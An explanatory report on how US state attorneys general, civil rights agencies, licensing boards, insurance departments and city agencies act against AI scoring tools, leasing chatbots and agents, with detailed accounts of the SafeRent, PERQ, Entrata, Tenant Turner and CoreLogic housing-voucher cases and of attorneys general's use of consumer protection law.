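# How State Regulators Police AI Agents, Chatbots and Automated Decisions in Consumer Markets

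## Which state and city bodies can act against an AI tool?

Companies in the United States use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen renters, price loans and insurance, sort job applications and answer customers' questions. When such a tool deceives or discriminates, state or city officials often handle the case, and no single body oversees the whole field. Some officials apply general laws against deception and discrimination, many of which predate the software by decades. Others apply newer statutes written with AI in mind, such as Colorado's law on automated decisions and New York City's law on hiring tools.

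Five kinds of state and city bodies handle most enforcement against AI tools. A state's attorney general (AG), its chief legal officer, can sue companies on behalf of the state and its residents. Civil rights agencies investigate discrimination in housing, work and other parts of daily life. Professional licensing boards decide who may practise medicine, broker property or do other work that requires a licence. Insurance departments supervise insurers, and city consumer agencies enforce local ordinances. California also has a dedicated privacy agency. Comprehensive privacy laws are now in effect in twenty states, by the count of the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), and AGs enforce most of them.

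### Scores, chatbots and agents

Officials need different evidence for each kind of tool. A score is software's estimate about a person, such as how likely an applicant is to pay the rent. It goes to the landlord, lender or employer, and the applicant may never see it. Statutes often cover scores under the broader term automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning software that processes personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or decision about a person. A chatbot is software that converses with people in ordinary language, so a false reply can mislead the customer directly. An AI agent pursues a goal by taking steps such as replying, booking, buying or deciding, with little human direction at each step. A leasing chatbot that only answers questions about parking is not an agent, but it becomes one when it can use the calendar and application system to book viewings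 and turn people away.

Most state cases so far concern scores and chatbots, probably because evidence about them is easier to get than evidence about agents. A scoring company applies one formula to thousands of people, so an investigator with the records can compare how different groups fare. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that testers can question a leasing chatbot remotely, quickly and anonymously, and keep a copy of the exchange. An agent's mistake is harder to isolate. A cancelled viewing may look like an ordinary slip, and the steps that led to it may run through several companies' systems.

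Even a simple AI tool often involves two companies, the developer that builds it and the deployer that uses it on consumers. Some state and city bodies can act against both, while others can act only against the deployer.

### What each body can do

Powers vary by state, but the usual pattern is this:

| Body | Law it enforces | What opens a case | What it can demand | Whom it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
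| Attorney general | Law against unfair or deceptive practices; antitrust law; most privacy laws; some federal consumer laws | A complaint, a news story or the office's own suspicion | Documents and sworn answers before any lawsuit; then court orders, refunds and penalties | Industries that the state's consumer law exempts, often insurers and utilities |
| Civil rights agency | State or city bans on discrimination | A complaint from a person, group or official; an undercover test | Documents, damages, penalties, a changed policy | Companies whose tools treat every group equally badly |
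| Licensing board | Licensing statutes and professional rules | A complaint, an undercover contact, a licence holder's conduct | Records; a fine, suspension or loss of licence; through a court, an end to unlicensed practice | Software companies that do no licensed work themselves |
| Insurance department | The state insurance code | A rate filing, a complaint, a routine examination | The insurer's files; changed rates or practices; fines | Landlords, lenders and employers; software vendors, in most cases, except through the insurers that use them |
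| City consumer agency | City ordinances and, in some states, state consumer law | A complaint or the agency's own inspection | Fines and changed practices | Conduct outside the city or outside the ordinance |

The AG has the widest reach of the five. Every state and the District of Columbia has authorised its AG to enforce consumer protection law, according to Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*. The main instrument is the UDAP law, a state statute that bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in trade. Most AGs can also obtain a company's files before they sue by issuing a civil investigative demand. Many offices can use such a demand to compel documents, written answers and sworn statements, as Stempson (2018) explains in *Consumer Protection*. For an AI tool, that could mean test results, complaint logs and the contract between developer and deployer. Some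 recipients challenge these demands. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Recent Decisions on CID Enforcement* (2024) includes a Massachusetts dispute over whether the state's courts had jurisdiction over the recipient.

Exemptions limit this power, sometimes severely. *Consumer Protection in the States* (Carter, 2018), a survey of all the UDAP laws for the nonprofit National Consumer Law Center, found that insurers were immune in 21 states and utilities in 14. Seven states exempted most lenders, and courts in Michigan and Rhode Island had read the law so narrowly that it covered almost no consumer transactions. Colorado, Nevada and Wyoming required the AG to prove that a company acted knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to show when a model errs. Most states allowed civil penalties, ranging from $1,000 to $50,000. Some legislatures have since amended their laws, so these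 counts show the kinds of gaps but may not be current. Small staffs also limit enforcement. Stempson found consumer divisions with as few as two people and as many as 45, and a two-person office may have the legal authority to investigate a scoring model but no one available to do it.

Civil rights agencies look for discrimination on grounds such as race or disability. That includes disparate impact, which is unjustified harm to a protected group from a neutral-looking practice, whether or not anyone intended it. The federal Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) refers fair housing complaints to these state and local agencies, which, by HUD's estimate, process about 75 percent of the country's total.

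An agency needs HUD's certification to take part, and *Certification and Funding of State and Local Fair Housing Enforcement Agencies* (2007), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists what its law must provide. The agency must have subpoena power, start work on a complaint within 30 days and be able to seek emergency relief. The law must allow for damages and for civil penalties or punitive damages. It must also allow testing, in which people pose as renters to see whether a landlord complies. Fifteen states and the District of Columbia are suing HUD over the terms of certification in a case filed on 16 March 2026, according to *State AGs Sue HUD Over Guidance Narrowing Fair Housing Enforcement* (The National Law Review, 2026).

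Testing can lead to a case that no renter would have known to bring. In 2014, the New York City Commission on Human Rights used testers in all 125 complaints it opened on its own initiative, according to testimony reported by The Habitat Group, a housing publisher. Those testers investigated human landlords and employers, but the method suits chatbots even better.

State law also determines who else can start a case. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights, in its *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), accepts complaints from people who say a practice harmed them, authorised organisations, the attorney general and the heads of a few state agencies. Legal Services of New Jersey asked the Division to add the insurance commissioner. The Division declined because the statute names the officials who can file, and it left any change to the legislature.

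A licensing board's power comes from its control over licences that professionals need to work. In March 2026 the California Department of Real Estate told brokers that, under current law, they and their licensees, not the technology provider, are responsible for an AI tool's inaccurate or misleading output. According to the trade publication firsttuesday Journal, the department compares asking AI to do licensed work with giving that work to an unlicensed assistant, which is unlawful. The Maryland Real Estate Commission similarly applies its guidelines on unlicensed employees, first issued in 1995, to online chat.

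Officials must ask a court to stop a company that has no licence to revoke. Pennsylvania's Department of State, for example, sued the chatbot company Character.AI in May 2026 over a character that users could take for a licensed psychiatrist. The case began when an investigator opened an account and started chatting, according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals* (2026).

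Insurance departments can examine a pricing model without waiting for a customer to complain. In many states insurers must file their rates, and departments also conduct market conduct examinations, which review how an insurer treats its customers. Other agencies tend to defer to them on insurance. New Jersey's Division mentioned insurance in its draft rules on disparate impact, then removed every reference after insurers objected. It acknowledged that the state's banking and insurance department regulates rates, forms and underwriting, but said the deletion did not change the scope of the civil rights statute.

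State law determines how much cities can do. Local governments in some states can sue under laws against unfair and deceptive acts or practices (UDAP), according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform (2023), a business group wary of such litigation. Other cities have only their own ordinances. City and state officials sometimes work together. In January 2026, New York City's mayor and the state attorney general jointly launched two executive orders against undisclosed fees and illegal subscriptions, according to Troutman Pepper Locke.

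### Settlements, deadlines and private lawsuits

A state that settles a consumer case usually chooses between two forms. An assurance of discontinuance is a company's formal promise to an AG to change its conduct, which the AG files with a court in place of a lawsuit. A consent decree is a settlement that a court enters as its own order. Stempson explains that the state also files a complaint with a consent decree, often on the same day, and can generally ask the court to hold the company in contempt for violating the decree.

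An assurance is quicker to reach and gentler on the company's reputation, but it still has legal force. The Massachusetts statute *Assurance of discontinuance of unlawful method or practice* lets the AG include payments to cover the investigation or compensate buyers, and reopen the matter at any time. If the company breaks the assurance, that is prima facie evidence that it violated the consumer law, which is enough for the AG to win the next case unless the company can rebut it.

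Some laws give companies a cure period, which is time to fix a violation before a regulator can penalise them. New Jersey has sent companies cure letters under its privacy law. Troutman Pepper Locke obtained copies and found that regulators were checking the accuracy of privacy notices, the design of appeals and whether opt-outs worked. A company can correct a notice in a week, but it would be harder to give an applicant back an apartment that has gone to someone else.

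People can also sue under a law themselves, without any agency, if it gives them a private right of action. Carter found that every state gave consumers this right under its UDAP law, but often with exceptions. Nine states stopped consumers from enforcing certain key bans or from suing certain kinds of business. Twenty-one did not allow suits over an intangible injury such as invasion of privacy, a serious limit when a tool leaks a profile rather than producing a false bill. Damages can also be small. In Colorado a consumer may recover actual losses or $500, whichever is greater, and triple the losses for bad faith, according to Justia's *Consumer Protection Laws*. Housing law is more generous. In any place with a HUD-certified agency, a victim of discrimination must have at least a year to sue, and the court must be able to award punitive damages.

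### One renter, four tools

A hypothetical renter has a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays part of a low-income tenant's rent directly to the landlord. Her state, also hypothetical, bans source-of-income discrimination, which means refusing renters or treating them worse because of how they pay.

Suppose a renter asks the chatbot on a large apartment building's website whether the building takes vouchers, and it answers no. She can file a complaint with the civil rights agency, which has power over this and can have a tester ask the chatbot the same question. The tester should preferably ask several times in different words, since the answer may change from one conversation to the next. If the chatbot also quoted a rent that left out a compulsory fee, the attorney general could treat the quote as deceptive. If a licensed broker runs the site and the chatbot has begun to negotiate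 lease terms, the real estate commission can take that up with the broker. The North Carolina Real Estate Commission, in *Using Chatbots & Automated Responses in Real Estate*, advises agents to limit such tools to common questions and scheduling.

Suppose a landlord rejects a renter because an old debt lowered her screening score. The civil rights agency can examine whether the score shuts out a protected group without good reason. New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights takes the view that tenant-screening reports can be challenged on this ground, even though its rules do not discuss them directly. The state attorney general can separately enforce the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which treats these reports as consumer reports. State law may also apply. *Attorney General Tong Releases Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Connecticut Attorney General's Office, lists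 tenant screening among the business uses of AI that the office's guidance on existing law addresses. The renter could also sue, as Massachusetts renters did against the scoring company SafeRent.

A third building accepts her, at a rent that a pricing program recommended. Competing landlords across the neighbourhood feed their rents into the same program. Nobody has singled her out, so the civil rights agency has little basis to act. The AG can investigate under antitrust law, on the theory that landlords who rely on one program for pricing have stopped competing. Troutman Pepper Locke's *2025 State AG Year in Review* reports that several AGs warned in 2025 that automated price-setting can break state competition laws. If her city had an ordinance on rent-setting software, a city agency could fine the landlord too.

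The lease requires renter's insurance, and her online quote is higher than her neighbour's. The insurance department handles pricing complaints like this one and can ask the insurer what data and model produced the price. The AG's consumer division may have no claim to bring. Alabama's UDAP law, for instance, exempts any person or activity subject to the state's insurance code, according to the National Consumer Law Center's state-by-state appendix to *Consumer Protection in the States* (2018). An AG's lawyer could still work on the case because, according to Stempson, some AGs' offices act as counsel to other state agencies, including insurance departments.

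## What have fair-housing cases changed in tenant screening and leasing chatbots?

Fair-housing cases have changed how several software companies treat renters with housing vouchers. SafeRent agreed to leave its scores out of many reports on these renters. The companies behind a leasing chatbot, a leasing call centre and an online system for booking viewings agreed to stop helping landlords turn voucher holders away. Renters and nonprofit groups started all of these cases, and a public agency joined as a party in only one. All the changes came from settlements. One case against a screening company went to trial, and the company won.

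### The test for unintended discrimination

The federal Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans discrimination in renting and selling homes on grounds such as race, national origin and disability. It does not cover paying with a voucher. Some states and cities ban source-of-income discrimination, but a renter who sues under the federal act has to connect the voucher to a ground that the act covers. Renters usually do this by claiming disparate impact. Black and Hispanic renters hold vouchers in disproportionate numbers, so a rule against vouchers excludes them disproportionately, whatever the landlord intended. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the act allows such claims.

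Federal courts take these claims in stages, and the burden of proof moves between the two sides. The Second Circuit's *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), a decision of the federal appeals court for Connecticut, New York and Vermont, gives the usual order:

1. The renter must show that a particular practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect on a protected group.
2. The defendant must then show that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.
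3. If the defendant succeeds, the renter can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same interest with a less discriminatory effect.

Suppose a landlord rejects everyone with unpaid credit card debt. A Black applicant shows that the rule rejects Black applicants at twice the rate of white applicants. The landlord responds with records showing that tenants with such debt miss rent payments more often. The applicant can still win if she shows that checking past rent payments would predict missed rent just as well and reject fewer Black applicants.

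A renter who shows a gap between groups must also trace it to the defendant's own policy, because the Supreme Court did not want companies held liable for inequalities they had not created. Screening companies have based their defences on this requirement, since there is always a landlord between their software and the renter.

### Louis v. SafeRent

In the spring of 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman with a voucher that paid about 69 percent of her rent, applied for an apartment in a Massachusetts complex run by Metropolitan Management Group. Metropolitan turned her down because her SafeRent Score was too low. She sent references from two landlords showing that she had paid early or on time for 16 years, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. Metropolitan replied that it took no appeals and could not override the screening result.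 She ended up in an apartment that cost $200 more a month in a high-crime area.

Louis sued SafeRent and Metropolitan in federal court in May 2022. Monica Douglas, another Black voucher holder, and the Community Action Agency of Somerville, a nonprofit that helps low-income renters, sued with her. Douglas's landlord had also rejected her over SafeRent's screening, but reversed the decision after a housing group helped her appeal. The two women brought a class action on behalf of voucher holders whom Massachusetts landlords had rejected because of their SafeRent Scores.

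The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023) sets out the renters' account of how SafeRent's tenant-screening score worked. SafeRent calculated a score from 200 to 800 using credit history, bankruptcy records, overdue accounts, payment performance and eviction history. Each landlord chose a minimum score, and SafeRent's report recommended accepting, declining or accepting with conditions. Landlords could not change the formula, and SafeRent did not tell them how much each factor counted.

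The renters objected to the credit data because it included debts that had nothing to do with rent. They also cited credit scores from October 2021, when the median was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. Among Black consumers, 45.1 percent had subprime scores, compared with 18.3 percent of white consumers. But a SafeRent Score is not a credit score, and the renters had no figures on how often SafeRent's customers rejected each group.

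The formula also did not account for housing vouchers. Housing authorities pay on average over 73 percent of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord, according to *Rental Applicants Using Housing Vouchers Settle Ground-Breaking Discrimination Class Action Against SafeRent* (2024), a press release from Greater Boston Legal Services, which represented the renters.

If an apartment rents for $2,000 a month and a voucher covers 73 percent, the housing authority pays the landlord $1,460 and the renter owes $540. When she misses a month, the landlord is short $540, compared with $2,000 when a tenant without a voucher misses one. She would have to miss payments almost four times as often to cost the landlord as much. Yet a formula that ignores vouchers gives the two tenants the same score if their credit and eviction records are identical.

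The voucher also makes her less likely to miss a payment, because $540 is easier to find than $2,000. A loan default from before she had the voucher is therefore weak evidence of whether she will pay her rent. A voucher does not stop a tenant from damaging the apartment or disturbing the neighbours, but references from previous landlords are much better evidence of that risk than a credit file, and Metropolitan had refused to consider the ones Louis sent.

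SafeRent's main defence was that it only scored applicants, and landlords decided whether to accept them. In July 2023, Judge Angel Kelley refused to dismiss the housing claims on that ground. The Fair Housing Act bans conduct that makes a home unavailable because of race, and the judge found nothing in it that limits liability to people who make housing decisions. The renters alleged that SafeRent did in effect decide, because it alone controlled the scores. It had marketed the product as a way to "automate human judgment", and Metropolitan had told Louis that an outside service had denied her tenancy.

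Massachusetts discrimination law is narrower than the federal act and lists the kinds of business it covers. It also bans aiding or abetting discrimination, and Kelley let the state claims against SafeRent proceed on that basis.

SafeRent and Metropolitan also argued that the renters had shown a gap in credit scores among the general population, but not in who got apartments. Judge Kelley accepted for the time being that the second gap could be inferred from the first. The renters could not say how heavily credit counted because SafeRent kept the weights secret, and the judge would not penalise them for that. SafeRent had not created the inequalities behind the credit scores, but this did not help its case because it had chosen to rely on the scores.

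Kelley dismissed one of the renters' claims, brought under the Massachusetts consumer protection law, because they had alleged nothing egregious or unscrupulous enough to count as an unfair practice. The state's attorney general enforces the same law. A score can therefore plausibly discriminate under housing law without being unfair under consumer law, which limits what an AG could do about it with a UDAP law alone.

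A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so Kelley's ruling let the case continue without finding that SafeRent had discriminated. When SafeRent settled, it still maintained that its scores complied with the law.

### What SafeRent agreed to

The two sides signed a settlement in March 2024, and Kelley gave it final approval on 20 November 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* records that the court awarded $1.1 million of this to the renters' lawyers. The remaining $1.175 million was for the renters, after administration costs and $10,000 awards to Louis and Douglas.

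The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) limits when SafeRent may give landlords its tenant-screening scores, which it sells in several versions. When a landlord uses the "affordable" version, SafeRent may report the applicant's records but not the score or any recommendation based on it. A landlord who uses the "market" or "no-credit" version must certify that the applicant does not currently have a housing voucher. Otherwise, the landlord gets only the records. SafeRent must also train landlords in the differences between the versions.

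A score can return to use if the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, finds it valid for voucher holders. The two sides can agree on a different organisation to check it. Landlords had no practical way to demand this kind of outside validation themselves.

The agreement has large exceptions. SafeRent may still pass on an ordinary credit score, such as a FICO score, as long as it names the company that produced it. Much of the renters' case was that credit scores do not measure whether a voucher holder will pay the rent, so landlords can keep using a number the renters objected to. A landlord can also read the underlying records and reject someone for an old debt without any score. The agreement does not require SafeRent to check whether an applicant has a voucher, so it relies heavily on landlords to certify this honestly.

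### Leasing software that turned vouchers away

The renters who sued SafeRent had to challenge a formula they could not see. Automated refusals of housing vouchers are much easier to prove because they leave a written record of the policy.

Elizabeth Richardson, a Black renter with a voucher, tried to rent at Northgate Court in Wheeling, Illinois. Harbor Group, a national landlord, managed the property and used an AI leasing assistant from the company PERQ. The assistant replied that the property would not accept her voucher. Richardson complained to Open Communities, a nonprofit fair-housing group in the Chicago suburbs.

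The group then spent more than six months investigating whether this was Harbor's general practice in several states. Open Communities (2024) reports that the investigation covered over 100 properties and found a consistent pattern of blanket refusals. A disparate-impact claim needs evidence of a policy at the outset, and the same automated refusal at many properties is much better evidence than a voucher refusal by one leasing agent, who may have misunderstood the rules.

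Richardson and the group sued Harbor, PERQ and several related companies in federal court in September 2023. To connect vouchers to race, they relied on the share of voucher holders who are Black, which is 78 percent in Illinois and 85 percent in the Chicago area, according to Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023). The parties settled after four months, before any judge weighed the evidence, and the defendants admitted nothing.

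They settled by consent decree and kept the financial terms confidential. Harbor agreed not to deny housing to voucher applicants based solely on their source of income. It also agreed to report its voucher applications and denials in eight states to Open Communities for two years, according to Evanston Now, a local news site. PERQ agreed not to supply any client with automated leasing replies that violate the Fair Housing Act by automatically denying housing to voucher applicants. Open Communities agreed to work with both companies on what the chatbot should tell people who ask about vouchers.

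Because of the word "solely," Harbor could still accept a voucher holder's application and then reject her for a low credit score. The dispute would then be about the kind of formula at issue in SafeRent. The reports on denials were the safeguard against this while they lasted.

A similar case in Washington, D.C., involved people answering the phones. The Equal Rights Center, a nonprofit, and the District's attorney general sued the owners and managers of the Adams View apartments, along with Entrata, a national software company that ran the property's leasing call centre. They alleged a pattern of source-of-income discrimination. District law bans such discrimination outright, so they did not need to show an effect on any racial group. The nonprofit started the case, according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Announces Resolution in Housing Voucher Discrimination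 Lawsuit*, apparently from 2023. The defendants agreed to pay a total of $235,000.

Entrata's other promises extend beyond the District. It must review its clients in every jurisdiction that bans source-of-income discrimination to make sure its screening questions do not lead to discrimination against voucher holders. In those places, it will also "hard code" its policy documents for landlords to show that they accept vouchers, and will answer renters accordingly. This makes acceptance the default, whereas each property manager could previously get the law wrong separately.

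Tenant Turner, whose software lets renters book viewings, settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance and two Pennsylvania nonprofits on 1 July 2026. The groups had investigated the platform using testers and a review of listings, and found that landlords could use its settings to stop voucher holders from booking viewings themselves. They had filed a complaint with a federal agency in May 2024.

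Tenant Turner denied that anyone had used its platform to discriminate and argued that voucher holders could still contact the landlord directly. But in a tight market, a renter who has to phone and wait may lose the apartment to someone else. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement* (2026), the company had removed the filter before it settled. It agreed to pay the groups $85,000, train staff and require new advertisers to certify that they comply with fair housing law. The announcement doesn't mention a similar requirement for landlords already on the platform.

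### Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic

SafeRent, formerly CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, defended both of the big screening lawsuits. The CoreLogic case concerned a different product, CrimSAFE, which searches criminal records.

Carmen Arroyo's son Mikhail suffered a traumatic brain injury in 2015. In April 2016 she asked to move to a larger apartment in her building in Windham, Connecticut, so that he could live with her. The building's manager, WinnResidential, ran his details through CrimSAFE and rejected him. The report showed "Record(s) Found". Arroyo did not learn until December that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which authorities later withdrew.

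With help from the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a nonprofit, Arroyo filed a complaint against WinnResidential with the state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities. WinnResidential told the commission that it did not know the facts behind the criminal record because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. The commission held a hearing on 13 June 2017. Ten days later WinnResidential let Mikhail move in.

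Arroyo and the center sued CoreLogic in April 2018, arguing that screening by criminal record disproportionately harms Black and Hispanic applicants. After a ten-day trial, a federal judge ruled in 2023 that the Fair Housing Act did not cover CoreLogic because the landlord, not CoreLogic, had turned Mikhail away.

On 20 February 2026 the Second Circuit upheld that result for a narrower reason. It held that the act exempts no type of defendant, so a screening company can in principle be liable, but the renter must prove that the company's conduct directly caused the denial. Arroyo had not proved this. Landlords who used CrimSAFE chose which types of offence counted, how serious they had to be and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions. They also decided what to do with a match, and in its report on Mikhail the company asked the landlord to check that the records applied to him.

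Arroyo also lost a separate claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. She had asked CoreLogic for Mikhail's file as his court-appointed conservator, but the company at first insisted on a power of attorney, which he was unable to give. The trial judge awarded damages, but the appeals court reversed the award because her copy of the conservatorship certificate lacked the required court seal.

The CoreLogic decision makes it harder to sue a company that supplies a filter and leaves the settings to landlords. Its effect on companies that supply scores is less clear. A landlord who uses CrimSAFE knows that it is excluding people with, say, theft charges from the past three years, whereas a landlord who used the SafeRent Score knew only the cut-off. Renters can therefore argue, as Louis did, that the formula itself excludes people. The company can reply that the landlord still chose the cut-off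 and signed the rejection letter, and the decision strengthens that reply in Connecticut, New York and Vermont. The decision does not bind the Massachusetts court that heard Louis's case, which is in a different circuit.

The Second Circuit also made it harder for nonprofits to sue. A plaintiff in federal court must have standing, meaning a real injury that the defendant caused. The Connecticut center argued that it had spent money investigating CoreLogic and educating the public about criminal record screening. The judges held that this was not enough, relying on a 2024 Supreme Court decision that an organisation cannot gain standing by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions.

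The Supreme Court's standing rule matters because nonprofits found most of the evidence in these cases. Judge Kelley accepted the Somerville agency's standing in 2023, before the Court ruled. Groups that run housing counselling services, as Open Communities does, have a better chance of establishing standing than groups that mostly do advocacy, because they can show that the discrimination interfered with their work for clients. A group can also sue together with a renter who was turned away, or complain to an agency. The rule limits federal courts but does not apply to state agencies, some of which accept complaints from organisations.

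### What public agencies contributed

Federal agencies gave the renters legal support that has since ended. In January 2023 the Justice Department (2023) filed a statement of interest, a brief the government submits in a lawsuit to which it is not a party, arguing in the SafeRent case that the Fair Housing Act covers screening companies. HUD supported the filing, and HUD's general counsel said that a screening policy is still subject to the act when an algorithm makes the decision, according to the Justice Department. Kelley ruled the same way six months later. The government filed a similar brief for Arroyo and the Connecticut center, but the Second Circuit ruled against them. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI + Tenant Screening* reports that the Justice Department has since dropped its disparate-impact regulations and enforcement.

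State and local agencies have mostly pursued landlords. As of December 2026, no state civil rights agency appears to have brought a public case against a tenant-screening vendor. The closest is the Entrata case, which an attorney general brought over a call centre's questions, not a score.

California's published voucher settlements are typical. In December 2025 the state's Civil Rights Department settled with Pierce Projects and other owners of at least 36 rental units, in a case that involved no software company. The owners allegedly refused to accept a voucher from a San Bernardino County tenant who had reached the top of the waiting list after several years in her apartment. She had to move out to keep the voucher. The owners agreed to pay her $110,000 and the department $35,000, and to put phrases such as "Section 8 welcome" (Section 8 is the main federal voucher programme) on rental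 applications, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *After Filing Fair Housing Lawsuit, State Secures Settlement with San Bernardino Landlords* (2025).

More complaints of this kind are pending, again against a landlord. In July 2026 the Housing Rights Initiative, a watchdog group, accused Greystar, the largest apartment owner in the country, of refusing vouchers in several states where that is illegal. Its testers had phoned Greystar's offices since the previous October, according to The New York Times' *Largest Landlord in the U.S. Accused of Widespread Fair Housing Violations* (2026). The group filed its complaints with state agencies and attorneys general, which will have to decide what to do.

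Landlords are an obvious target because a renter knows who turned her down but may never learn which company scored her. An agency that wants to investigate the screening company has to ask for the software contract and the data. The Connecticut commission might have done so when WinnResidential said it relied on CoreLogic, but the complaint sought to get Mikhail into the apartment, and he moved in.

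A case against a landlord can still change how screening works. In a Washington, D.C., settlement, the landlord AIR agreed to ask applicants whether they have a voucher before it runs credit and income checks, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition. This addresses the flaw in the SafeRent formula from the landlord's side, because the landlord knows how much of the rent the voucher will pay before it considers the rest.

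### New Jersey's rules

New Jersey's disparate-impact rules took effect on 15 December 2025. Courts in the state had already applied the same general test for at least 20 years, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), but in housing cases the landlord must now prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists, whereas the federal test requires the renter to identify one. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the state's Division on Civil Rights defended this partly on the grounds that claimants have little insight into how companies make decisions, especially lenders that increasingly rely on automated tools.

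A landlord can meet the burden by showing which options it considered and why it chose the one it did. A landlord that bought a ready-made score without asking how it worked would have little to show. The rules also require empirical evidence from both sides, such as the share of applicants from each group who got an apartment. A renter's own experience can support that evidence but cannot replace it, so she must obtain the data before the burden shifts to the landlord.

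The rules are much less direct about software. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights defines automated tools only for employment, as systems that aim to "automate, aid, or replace" human decisions about workers and job applicants. But the housing examples include credit history, criminal history and income thresholds, according to JD Supra's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*. The SafeRent Score used credit history, and CrimSAFE searches for criminal history. The examples are not exhaustive, which leaves room for the Division's view that renters can challenge screening reports.

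New Jersey's 2025 guidance treats algorithmic discrimination as already illegal under the state's Law Against Discrimination and applies this to tenant screening, according to NCJAR's *Algorithmic Discrimination Real Estate What NJ Realtors Need to Know Now*. Screening companies are harder to reach because the rules do not list them by name. The rules apply to employers, housing providers, brokers, lenders and others already covered by the statute. The New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S4279*, a bill from the 2026–27 session, deals directly with automated tenant screening and lending.

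### Whom the settlements bind, and for how long

The renters' lawyers called the SafeRent agreement precedent-setting, but a settlement binds only the companies that sign it. Other screening companies may well copy its terms to avoid a lawsuit. The promises made by the companies that settled also differ a good deal in scope and duration.

| Company | Where its promise applies | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
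| SafeRent | No state named in the limits on scores; payments only to Massachusetts applicants | Late March 2030 at the latest |
| Harbor Group | Voucher reports from eight states | Reporting was for two years from early 2024 |
| PERQ | All its clients | No end date announced |
| Entrata | Every jurisdiction that bans source-of-income discrimination | No end date announced |
| Tenant Turner | Its whole platform | No end date announced |

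Accounts differ on where the SafeRent limits apply. eWeek, a technology news site, reported that they apply nationwide, while the renters' law firm, Cohen Milstein, describes them as protecting voucher holders in Massachusetts. The agreement's section on scores refers to SafeRent's customers without mentioning any state, which fits eWeek's account better. The law firm may have been describing only the people it represented.

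These changes do not help renters without vouchers. Louis and Douglas argued that SafeRent's reliance on credit history hurts Black and Hispanic applicants in general, but they sued only on behalf of voucher holders, and the limits on scores cover only that group. SafeRent can still score Black applicants without vouchers as it did before, and its competitors can do the same for all Black applicants, with or without vouchers. Entrata's promise applies only where source-of-income laws do, so renters elsewhere gain little from it.

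Enforcement depends heavily on the people who brought the cases. In the SafeRent case, the court can enforce the agreement for five years, but someone would have to notice a breach and tell the judge. Open Communities monitored Harbor itself, but the two-year monitoring period has ended, along with Harbor's duty to report its voucher denials. In California, by contrast, the landlords report to the state agency that sued them.

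The SafeRent deadline comes later because the five years run from the day the company certified that it had made the changes, which it had to do within twelve months of signing in March 2024. Greater Boston Legal Services described outside validation as a condition for any new score SafeRent uses after the five years, but the agreement itself places that condition within the five-year period. Under that wording, SafeRent could start scoring voucher holders again in the spring of 2030 without outside validation.

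## How do attorneys general use general consumer law against AI companies?

Attorneys general treat AI much like any other product. If a company misleads people about its AI product, or uses it in a way that unfairly harms them, the AG can sue under the state's law against unfair and deceptive acts and practices (UDAP). Texas used this approach against a company that sold AI to hospitals in 2024, and Massachusetts used it against a student lender in 2025. In 2026 at least ten states sued the makers of chatbots. The Texas and Massachusetts cases settled and the chatbot suits are recent, so judges have had little chance to decide how far these laws apply to AI.

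### What the state has to prove

A UDAP law covers conduct in trade or commerce, whatever technology the company uses, so an AG can apply it to AI without waiting for a new statute. Massachusetts AG Andrea Campbell issued an advisory on this in April 2024. In it, she explained that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to algorithmic decisions as they would in any other setting (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

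Deception and unfairness are separate claims. A company deceives consumers when it makes a statement or omits a fact in a way likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to their choice. If a lender advertises that it has checked its model for bias when nobody has, the advert is deceptive even if the model turns out to be fair. The attorney general can prove the case with the advert and the absence of test results, without working out how the model reaches its scores.

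A company's practice can be unfair even if the company makes no false statement. Some states ask whether the practice offends public policy or is immoral, oppressive or unscrupulous. Others ask whether it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Suppose the same lender says nothing about bias, but its model charges graduates of certain colleges more. Borrowers cannot avoid a formula they cannot see, so the dispute under the second test would be about how much they lost and whether better predictions of default justify that loss. The first test can be harder to meet, and the renters' consumer claim against SafeRent failed under it.

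Most AGs can obtain a court order without proving that the company meant any harm, but penalties often depend on what it knew. In Kentucky, a court can impose up to $2,000 for each wilful violation and up to $25,000 each time a company breaks an injunction. The total depends heavily on what the court counts as one violation. If 10,000 Kentucky account holders relied on a wilfully misleading safety page, for example, the maximum penalty would be $2,000 if the court counted the page as one violation, or $20 million if it counted each account.

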